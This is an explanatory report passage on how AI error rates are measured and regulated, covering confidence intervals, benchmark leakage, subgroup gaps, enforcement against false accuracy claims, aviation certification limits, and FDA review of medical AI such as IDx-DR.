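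For more complicated metrics, developers often calculate the interval by bootstrapping. The computer draws 1,000 scans at random from the original 1,000, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the metric again. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If some patients contributed several scans, the computer should draw patients instead of scans, because ten scans of one person provide less information than scans of ten people.

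Common ways of reporting benchmark results may not accurately measure the uncertainty in those results, according to NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the agency's guidance on the subject. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that a separate NIST draft recommends that evaluators publish confidence intervals or standard errors.

### When the test differs from real use

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If the test cases don't resemble the ones the system will handle in use, even a very narrow interval can be far from the true error rate.

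The US company Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed that it was over 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that the underlying model could accurately classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. The model correctly identified about 53% of non-academic text written by AI, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025).

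Such drops happen because a model learns any pattern that helps it in training, including patterns that exist only in the training data. For example, dermatologists might place a ruler beside the moles that worry them most. A model trained on their photos could learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. It would do well on test photos from the same clinics and badly on photos people take at home.

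A similar gap appears with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs. They call their findings preliminary but consistent with a growing number of reports that agents do worse in real use than on benchmarks.

Results can also be too good because test questions have leaked into the training data. This happens easily when the benchmark is online and a developer trains a model on text from the internet. If 200 of 1,000 questions have leaked, a model that has memorized those answers and gets 60% of the others right will score 68%. A model with internet access during the test may similarly look up the answers. With medical images, a leak can occur when developers put photographs of the same patient in both the training set and the test set.

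One solution is to keep the test secret. In July 2026 NIST started an evaluation programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Researchers can contribute data sets and receive a comparison of how leading models perform on them. Secrecy prevents leaks but makes it harder for outsiders to check the test for wrong labels or missing groups.

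### When an average hides a group

A good overall rate can hide a bad one for a smaller group. In a hypothetical test, a melanoma app is given 200 melanomas, 180 on light skin and 20 on dark skin. It catches 171 of those on light skin (95%) and 12 of those on dark skin (60%). Its overall sensitivity is 91.5%, even though it misses two in five melanomas on dark skin. The result for dark skin is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 78%, because the test included so few cases.

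Developers can reduce this problem through stratified sampling, which means choosing a test set that contains the right proportion of each group. This gets difficult with several characteristics at once. Two sexes, five age bands and five ethnic groups make 50 combinations. If 2% of the images in a set of 2,000 show a melanoma, there are only 40 melanomas, an average of less than one per combination.

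Developers therefore often balance each characteristic separately. The test set may then have enough women and enough Black patients but hardly any Black women, so developers could miss a high error rate for them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that less obvious characteristics can matter, such as the type of camera or how difficult the case is. The developer's choice of which characteristics to balance affects which patients the test is likely to reveal errors for.

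### Accurate models that disagree about the same person

Two models can have the same error rate and still make different decisions about the same person. If two CV-sorting models each misjudge 100 of 1,000 applicants, but they never misjudge the same applicant, the employer's choice of model determines the result for 200 applicants.

Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues measure it in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) by training many models for the same task and keeping those nearly as accurate as the best one. For each person, they then calculate a "conflict ratio", the share of these models that disagree with the majority. If 70 of 100 models reject an applicant and 30 accept, the ratio is 0.3. It ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly.

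One experiment used data on whether US defendants reoffended. An exhaustive search found over 2 million simple models of comparable accuracy, and for about 52% of people, at least one of these models gave a different prediction from the rest. A single differing model among the 2 million is enough to put a person in the 52%, so a high conflict ratio is better evidence that a decision was arbitrary.

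The results also depend on what counts as comparable accuracy. In a test on US employment data, the best model was right about 78% of the time, and the researchers counted any model within 10 percentage points of it as comparable. An employer would have good reason to choose a model that is right 78% of the time over one that is right 68% of the time, so some of the disagreement in that test was not arbitrary.

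A developer can find people with conflicting results without training millions of models. On the reoffending data, comparing 500 models revealed disagreement about 48% of people, close to the 52% from the exhaustive search. Varying the training data matters more than adding models. In an experiment with artificial data, 200 models trained on random resamples revealed disagreement that mostly didn't appear among 10,000 models trained on identical data.

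Frohnapfel and colleagues want developers to give deployers a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for each person, so that a human can look at the cases where models disagree. They argue that this would help developers comply with the AI Act, which requires them to give a system's accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons". That phrase may only mean particular kinds of people, and they acknowledge that their advice to deployers goes beyond what the Act requires. A low conflict ratio doesn't prove that a decision is right, because models trained on the same faulty labels can all make the same mistake.

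### When a company publishes a false error rate

Consumer protection law prohibits misleading advertising, including misleading error rates. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment plans. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). A hallucination is an incorrect or misleading statement that an AI system generates. Texas alleged that the company's accuracy claims were false, misleading or deceptive, and that these claims had led four major hospitals to give Pieces patient data.

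Customers had little chance of checking such a low rate. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At the advertised rate, fewer than 54 would contain a severe hallucination. To support the claim by testing, a customer would have to check hundreds of thousands of summaries, even if none contained a severe error. A narrower definition of "severe" would also produce a lower rate.

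For five years, the settlement requires Pieces to explain what any metric it advertises means and how it calculated the result, unless it hires an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about the known limitations of its products, including the risk that inaccurate output could injure patients. The company denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement terms do not include a corrected rate, so they do not resolve that dispute.

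In the Workado case, the FTC had a measurement, 53%, to compare with the company's claim that its AI-text detector was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the claim was false, misleading or unsupported, and one of its directors said the detector "did no better than a coin toss". The coin-toss comparison may be unfair. The FTC announced the 53% as the accuracy on "general-purpose content", but its legal analysis describes that content as AI-generated text. If the testers used only AI-generated text, 53% was the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI text it caught, and does not measure how often it mislabeled human writing. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and never flagged human writing would be much better than a coin toss, though still far below what Workado promised.

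The FTC's order against Workado became final in August 2025 (Goodman and Metrey, 2025, *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims*). It bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Workado must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC regular compliance reports. The order does not fine the company for the original claim, but each later violation could cost up to $53,088. Crowell & Moring (2025), in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*, noted that the standard for competent and reliable evidence about AI was still developing.

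More recent US cases have mostly concerned what a product can do rather than how often it makes mistakes. The FTC accused Growth Cave of falsely promising software that would "automate nearly 100%" of the work of running an online course, according to DLA Piper (2026). In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other companies to pay a total of $930,000 over claims about an AI marketing service.

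The Italian Competition Authority (2026) investigated the chatbot companies DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI for saying too little about errors. It closed the investigations in April 2026 without finding that the companies had broken the law. In return, they agreed to place permanent warnings about hallucinations below their chat windows and to warn customers before they register or pay. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations. The warnings don't have to include an error rate, so they are little help in choosing between chatbots.

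The FTC's latest proposal on AI accuracy would not fill that gap. Its draft policy statement of July 2026 argues that a company may deceive consumers if it secretly steers a model's answers towards ideological goals. Mistakes caused by technical limitations would generally not raise the same concern, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". With or without the proposal, rules against false advertising apply only to companies that make a claim, so an American company can usually avoid the risk by publishing no error rate.

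## How is an acceptable failure rate set, and can testing prove it is met?

To decide whether a system is good enough, somebody has to compare its measured error rate with an acceptance criterion, the performance it must show before people may use it. The EU AI Act leaves most developers to write their own criteria. Industries with longer experience of dangerous machines use five main kinds.

### Five kinds of acceptance criterion

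The simplest way to set an acceptable failure rate is to fix a number, which a regulator usually does. For example, each critical system on a civil airliner may fail catastrophically no more than once per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of even one catastrophic failure of a given system over 30 years. An aircraft has many such systems, so the limit for each has to be strict.

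Setting an acceptable failure rate requires agreement on what counts as a failure and on the unit, such as hours or flights, over which failures are counted. Flight controls are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may describe the danger better than a rate per hour. A reactor's emergency shutdown system goes unused for years, so engineers use the probability that it fails when needed. A failure rate cannot serve as a criterion if it is too low for anyone to check.

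A regulator or developer can instead require a system to be at least as good as a human. This suits work in which people often fail. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. The comparison requires measurements of human performance under the same conditions, which for driving means data from an enormous number of miles. Someone must also choose which human to compare the system with, since an average surgeon, an excellent one and a tired one have different error rates. A system that fails less often on average can still make new kinds of mistake. A robot that halved surgical deaths might still kill some patients whom any surgeon would have saved, and the same fault could recur in every hospital that bought it.

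When a new technology replaces an existing one, regulators often ask that it be no worse. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which certifies aircraft in the EU, wrote in a summary of its proposed AI rules that it expects them to "maintain the current level of safety". This assumes that the current level is acceptable and that the old and new systems do the same job. Suppose a control room replaces its alarm with one that misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. The change makes the room safer if the operators respond to every alarm, but more dangerous if they start ignoring them. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the comparison is easy only when the new alarm mimics the old one almost perfectly.

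British safety law takes cost into account by requiring companies to make many risks as low as is reasonably practicable. In 1949 the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If a hospital could prevent one missed tumour a year by paying a second radiologist £20,000 to read borderline scans, it could hardly refuse, but it probably could if the price were £20 million. The company first decides which precautions are reasonably practicable, and an inspector or a court may later disagree.

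This approach assumes that people can weigh money against injuries. Used alone, it would also allow a very dangerous product if every improvement were expensive enough. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore also sets a limit, normally treating a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public as intolerable, whatever the cost of reducing it. For AI, the practicable precautions can also change within months as developers find new training and testing methods.

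Finally, a criterion can require a process without setting a numerical target. A committee of engineers writes rules for design, review and testing, and a product passes if its developer followed them. Most of the AI Act works this way. There is little evidence for the underlying assumption that good practice leads to reliable products. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed again at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance that the next product falls short is therefore 1 in 12.

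Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the industry had collected hardly any better evidence. Engineers who used IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, still could not agree on how reliable a system must be if its developer had followed the standard.

### The zero-failure rule

A developer with a demanding target will hope to see no failures during testing. A test without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

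Let p be the probability that the system fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect another, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which such a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

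p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a scan reader catches all 300 tumours in a test, it could still miss up to 1% of tumours in use. The same rule applies to hours of operation if the chance of failure is the same in each hour.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 300 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
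| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The last row is aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. Testing to that limit would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developer then fixed the fault, the repaired software would be a new product, and a cautious tester would start counting again.

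Testers can also easily overestimate how many of their trials are independent. A camera that films a landing at 30 frames a second produces thousands of pictures of the same runway in the same light. If the system recognises the runway in one picture, it will probably recognise it in the rest, so the landing is closer to one trial than to thousands.

### Why software cannot be tested to one in a billion

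In 1993 two papers drew this conclusion for software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, estimated that testing would take 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Their figure is higher than the one in the table because they allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight and calculated the average wait for one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years.

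Engineers had hoped to shorten such tests by extrapolation. The failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, so a curve fitted to the early fixes might predict the rate after later ones. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and 0.08% after its sixth. But the programs would each need 9 to 58 fixes to reach the reliability that flight requires, and finding the last of those bugs alone would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

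Progress in debugging slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also considered how confident an observer can be in a program after testing it. If the observer starts out knowing nothing about the program, 1,000 hours without a failure justify only 50% confidence that it will run another 1,000 without one. Reaching 50% confidence in a billion failure-free hours therefore takes a billion hours of testing without a failure. An observer who already trusts the program can accept a shorter test, but then most of the confidence comes from the earlier trust, which needs its own evidence.

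In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that their basic conclusion still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but confidence in the results then depended on the simulator and on the software that judges whether each answer is right. A billion simulated landings would reveal little about how a system handles sleet if nobody had programmed sleet into the simulator. They also rejected some readers' assumption that they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how confident one needs to be.

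### How aviation manages without the test

Aircraft certification starts with an analysis of the whole aircraft, and regulators do not require 3 billion hours of testing. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out what would happen if each one failed, and set stricter limits for those whose failure would do more damage. The 10⁻⁹ limit applies only where a failure could be catastrophic. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

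Redundancy is one way to meet these requirements. If two flight computers each break down once in 100,000 hours, and their breakdowns are independent, both will break down in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Testing whether one computer meets the 100,000-hour rate takes about 300,000 hours, which is possible if many copies are tested at once.

This calculation works for physical breakdowns but not for software bugs, because two computers running the same program will fail on the same input. Even when separate teams write different versions, the teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli described an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

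A feasible test can easily miss joint failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. If the engineers then assumed independence, their estimate of the failure rate for a three-version system would be about 300 times too low.

Designers can also limit the harm that one component can cause. If an autopilot relied solely on an AI system that finds the runway in camera images, a wrong answer could crash the aircraft. The same wrong answer would usually do no harm if the autopilot ignored the AI system whenever it disagreed with the satellite position and the radio altimeter, so the permitted error rate could be much higher. UK nuclear industry guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini applied this principle. Under them, a plant designer could never assume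 that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Anyone who needed better protection had to add a separate safety system.

For the software itself, aviation relies on required development practices. The current rules, DO-178C, divide software into five levels according to how much harm a failure could do. At the strictest level, the developer must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. The tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and someone other than the author must check much of the work. These practices do not produce a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini reported that the committee behind an earlier version, DO-178B, had looked for a way to estimate the probability of software errors and decided that no existing method was trustworthy enough.

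They found it illogical that the official 10⁻⁹ limit excluded software faults. If the limit came from an analysis of how much risk an aircraft may carry, it should cover every cause of failure. Some engineers have since used the 1993 argument to defend DO-178B, saying that regulators could not demand a proof that nobody can give. Others consider it self-deception to assign any failure probability to design faults. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini answered that both groups still had to show which practices lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probabilities.

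The safety record favours the existing approach, but correct code does not make an aircraft safe if its specification is wrong. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. Its source dates from 2011, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The software followed its specification, so the claim may still be literally true. But DO-178 takes the specification's safety goals from the analysis of the aircraft, which in this case was wrong.

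### Adapting the rules to machine learning

DO-178C's method does not work for a trained neural network, because no line of the network's code corresponds to the requirement "recognise a runway". SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a review by a committee of engineers, explained why the industry could not reliably apply its existing standards to AI.

SAE, a US-based engineering association, and EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, formed the committee in 2019. It is now writing a standard for aircraft systems and ground equipment that use machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on a draft that August and called it a "process standard", so the standard belongs with the criteria that prescribe a method of work.

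SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to US regulators, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a later target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), are due in June 2027.

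EASA is writing binding rules at the same time. The AI Act leaves aircraft to aviation law, so EASA must add the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to its own rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025. It covers AI that assists people or works alongside them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The public could comment until March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

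In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". A developer must declare the conditions in which its system will operate, and show that its data represent those conditions and that the system works safely and reliably within them, including in abnormal and borderline cases. The required effort depends on how much people rely on the output. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone independently checks everything it produces. The paper gives regulators a list of questions to ask but does not set a failure rate for a model to meet.

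The agency also grades AI by the role left to people. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it can operate with little or no human intervention as events unfold. One product of the level 1 type is Kairós Aeroespacial's cockpit assistant, which helps a crew compare options. Ryan reported that the company told pilots they remain the decision-makers. Leaving the decision to pilots limits the consequences of an error only if they notice it.

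Level 3 removes that protection. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published draft guidance that covers level 3 for the first time, along with reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August. The guidance is not yet law. Until the rules are ready, EASA approves AI products one at a time under "special conditions", and it has already applied its earlier guidance this way. It has also managed an EU-funded research project. EASA lists among the project's main subjects how a developer could demonstrate that its data are representative and that a model will work on cases that weren't in its training data. A process standard for machine learning most needs a reliable method for demonstrating these two things.

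### A proposal to fix the number and test for it

Levy and Perl, researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want AI regulators to return to setting a fixed maximum failure rate. Their April 2026 paper proposes two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations, ε, within which the system must meet it. These variations might include glare, dirt on a lens or electronic noise. Second, the developer uses a statistical tool to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system passes only if that bound is no higher than δ.

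The paper compares δ to a speed limit. By choosing a limit, a society accepts the crashes that still happen below it in return for faster travel. The paper argues that engineers cannot make this choice for everyone else, and that an authority should announce it before testing begins. This would close a gap in the AI Act, which lets a developer set its own threshold. Outsiders with access to the system could also check the result by repeating the test against the same two parameters.

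The tool, called RoMA, does not need to see inside the model. For a car's emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, the test would run as follows:

1. RoMA takes a photograph in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian and makes many randomly altered copies, none altered by more than ε allows.
2. It runs the copies through the system and records the highest score that each one produces for a wrong answer.
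3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them with a standard formula and checks again.
4. From the fitted curve, it calculates the probability that a wrong answer's score will cross the threshold for failure.
5. A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

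To check RoMA's accuracy, researchers compared it with an exact method on 300-neuron networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. The exact method divides up all possible inputs and counts the failures. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's probabilities were within 1% of the exact ones. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and did not finish within a day on slightly larger networks. Modern networks are far larger, so nobody can make the same comparison for them.

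Agreement within 1% is good enough for a system that may fail once in 20 attempts, but it is not evidence about failure rates near one in a billion. The paper reports a similar comparison for a language model in percentage points (94.44% against a true 94.61%). If the 1% is also in percentage points, the possible error is 10 million times the 10⁻⁹ limit the paper proposes for the braking system.

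A short test could appear to show such a low rate if its scores are assumed to follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), in which about one value in a billion lies more than six standard deviations above the average. RoMA could therefore test 1,000 altered photographs, find that the failure threshold is six standard deviations above the average score, and report a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ even though none of the photographs caused a failure. But 1,000 scores can only confirm the curve's shape in the range they cover. The method assumes that the shape holds six standard deviations out, and Butler and Finelli warned against the same extrapolation from moderate failure rates to extremely low ones.

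The scores do not always follow a bell curve even in the middle. When a language model's input contains random typing errors, the scores often fail the check after rescaling. RoMA's estimates were still close to the truth in the reported comparison, but Levy and Perl accept that RoMA cannot provide a formal certificate in such cases. They suggest narrowing ε until the scores pass, and stating clearly which inputs the certificate leaves out. A developer's certificate could then cover only conditions in which the scores pass, and leave out conditions its customers meet.

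The margin in the last step comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for almost any data but needs very large samples. A margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, photographs. At a million photographs a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The paper presents the braking system as a proof of concept and gives no measured failure rate for it.

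Their certificate would also cover less than a normal failure rate, because the test starts from photographs that the system already reads correctly. If the system missed 2% of pedestrians in clear pictures, those misses would not count. The test would measure robustness, meaning how often glare or dirt turns a right answer into a wrong one, and a regulator would still need a separate accuracy test.

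The proposal is more promising for less extreme targets. A regulator could require a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 under stated disturbances, and a developer could show that its system meets that limit by counting failures directly, without relying on the bell curve. Separating the public choice of an acceptable rate from the technical test of whether a system meets it does not require RoMA.

### When the tested range is not the world

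Any certificate of this kind covers only the range of inputs that someone chose to test. A braking system may handle every permitted level of glare and still miss a pedestrian in a carnival costume. Safety tests for AI often have this weakness. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for risks the designers already knew about, and only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

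Even familiar conditions can occur more or less often than expected. Levy and Perl would divide the permitted failure rate between conditions and weight each one by how often drivers meet it. Suppose glare gets a share of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour and affects 1% of driving time. The system may then fail up to 5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour of glare. In a country where the winter sun is low and glare affects 10% of driving time, the same software would use ten times the share allotted to glare.

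Levy and Perl answer that their certificate never applied outside ε. They propose a monitor that detects when conditions are outside the tested range and brings the car to a safe stop. This helps with fog or a dirty lens, which a monitor can measure. It helps less with the carnival costume, since the picture is sharp and the system has no sign that anything is unusual. The monitor can also miss a change in conditions, so it needs its own acceptable failure rate.

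The objection applies to every test before release, including those under DO-178C. Such tests are still useful, because a system that fails within its tested range is not ready for anything wider, and buyers can at least see from a published range which conditions nobody has checked. But a certificate cannot by itself establish a failure rate in real use. The lower the permitted rate, the more the unexpected cases matter. If one hour in a million brings a situation outside the tested range and the system fails in a tenth of those hours, its failure rate is at least 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the aviation limit, however well it did in the test.

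### Safety cases

Some industries require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, because no single test can prove this. Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator writes the case, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

A safety case starts from one main claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For the hospital's scan reader, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to help radiologists read adult chest scans at that hospital. This would depend on several others:

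- The software misses no more than 10% of tumours, which a test on 2,000 tumours could support.
- The test patients resemble the hospital's own, which a comparison of ages, scanners and tumour sizes could support.
- Radiologists catch most of what the software misses, which requires a trial with radiologists who see its output.
- The hospital will notice if performance drops, which requires a working system for comparing results with later diagnoses.

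Setting the argument out like this shows a reviewer where it is weakest. In many hospitals that would be the third claim, because a developer can test software without measuring how radiologists use it. The format also lets developers combine different kinds of evidence, although Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a good development record and a long test without failures together justify only slightly more confidence than either alone. In 2011 they recommended that developers state their confidence in each claim, since the evidence and assumptions behind it may be wrong.

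The person who writes a safety case usually wants the system approved, and may collect only evidence in its favour. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that its safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and so missed the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe. The main protection against this is a reviewer who is independent of the developer and has time to look for missing hazards, but the AI Act does not require one for most stand-alone systems.

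## How accurate must medical AI be?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no general minimum accuracy for medical AI. It judges each product against thresholds that suit its intended use. In April 2018 it authorised the first AI system that diagnoses patients without a doctor checking the result, and the records of that decision show where such thresholds can come from.

### IDx-DR, the first autonomous test

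Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until it threatens sight, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks, but many don't get them. The US company IDx designed its IDx-DR software so that a primary care clinic could do the check without an eye specialist. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to a specialist, if it detects "more than mild" retinopathy, or another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

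Before the trial, IDx set thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, who published the trial in 2018, treated sensitivity as the measure of safety because a patient whose disease the software misses goes without treatment, while a false alarm leads to a visit to a specialist. They also cited older studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases, so software that caught 85% would be a clear improvement. But those doctors had examined different patients, often decades earlier, and the trial did not test doctors against the software.

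The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography operated the system after short training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a cross-sectional scan of each retina, and specialist readers at the University of Wisconsin graded these images to set the reference standard. This was a stricter comparison than asking doctors to label the software's own photographs, because the readers could see disease that those photographs didn't show.

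The results covered 819 people. Another 48 lacked a complete reference result, and the software could not read the photographs of 33.

| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refers the patient | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software clears the patient | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The FDA calculated a sensitivity of 87.4% (173 ÷ 198) and a specificity of 89.5% (556 ÷ 621) directly from these counts. The published paper gives 87.2% and 90.7% because it corrects for the way the trial recruited patients. To find enough people with the disease, the recruiters sought out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. These patients are more likely to have mild retinopathy, which is easy to confuse with the more serious kind, so they probably caused extra false alarms. The correction estimates how the software would have done with ordinary clinic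 patients.

Both versions pass the thresholds, but the margin for sensitivity is small. The paper's 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be below 85%. The trial's formal statistical test was less demanding than the thresholds suggest, because it only had to show that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. Abràmoff founded the company that made the software and paid for the trial. An outside organisation locked the software before the trial and the Wisconsin readers worked independently, which reduced the risk of bias.

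An 85% threshold would be hard to defend for a disease that kills within days. Retinopathy usually develops over years, so if the software wrongly clears a patient, the next annual test may still find the damage, although the same software could miss it again.

### From one decision to a rule for a whole type of device

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. High-risk devices (class III) need clinical evidence and full approval. Most AI devices are moderate-risk (class II) and reach the market by a shorter route called 510(k), in which the developer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If a new device has no such equivalent and its risk is low or moderate, the developer can ask for a "De Novo" classification, as IDx did.

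When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new device type and usually attaches special controls, which are binding requirements for every product of that type. The special controls for retinal diagnostic software, the type that includes IDx-DR, require clinical data on sensitivity and specificity, a training programme for the people who take the photographs, and tests of whether users can operate the device correctly. The 85% and 82.5% thresholds applied only to IDx's own trial and are not part of the special controls.

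A recent example is software that analyses images from a capsule endoscope, a camera that the patient swallows. The FDA first classified this software in December 2023 and published the formal order on 30 November 2026. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), a digest that a program compiles from official records, lists algorithm failure, false positives and electromagnetic compatibility (whether the equipment and other electronics interfere with each other) among the risks that the special controls address. The FDA typically pairs each risk with one or more controls. For false positives, these might be a clinical test of how often they occur and a label that gives doctors the result. A company that wants to sell similar software must meet the same controls, and can use the first product as its comparison in a 510(k) submission.

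Later eye tests followed this route, including Eyenuk's EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020. In its published trial, EyeArt had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 85.0%, so it missed fewer patients than IDx-DR but referred more healthy ones. A test can therefore count as "substantially equivalent" even if it balances the two kinds of error differently.

Few AI devices have been tested in trials like these. Wu and colleagues examined 130 devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2020 and found that, for 126 of them, the only published tests were retrospective, meaning that developers ran the software on stored scans. Such tests leave out the doctors who will use the output, but they are much cheaper and may be enough for a tool that only measures the size of an organ on a scan.

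### Approving an update before it exists

The FDA regulates devices on the assumption that they stay largely the same after authorisation, and a significant change normally needs a new submission. This suits a hip implant better than software that its developer could improve every few months. A 2022 law lets developers include a predetermined change control plan in their submission, describing the changes they expect to make and how they will test each one. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, they can make those changes without a new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective.

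A plan for the hospital's scan reader might allow the developer to retrain the model on images from new scanners. It would name the test set, require at least 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and explain how hospitals would learn of the update. If a retrained version reached only 88% sensitivity, the developer could not release it under the plan. The developer also could not use the plan to extend the model to children's scans, because that would be a new use.

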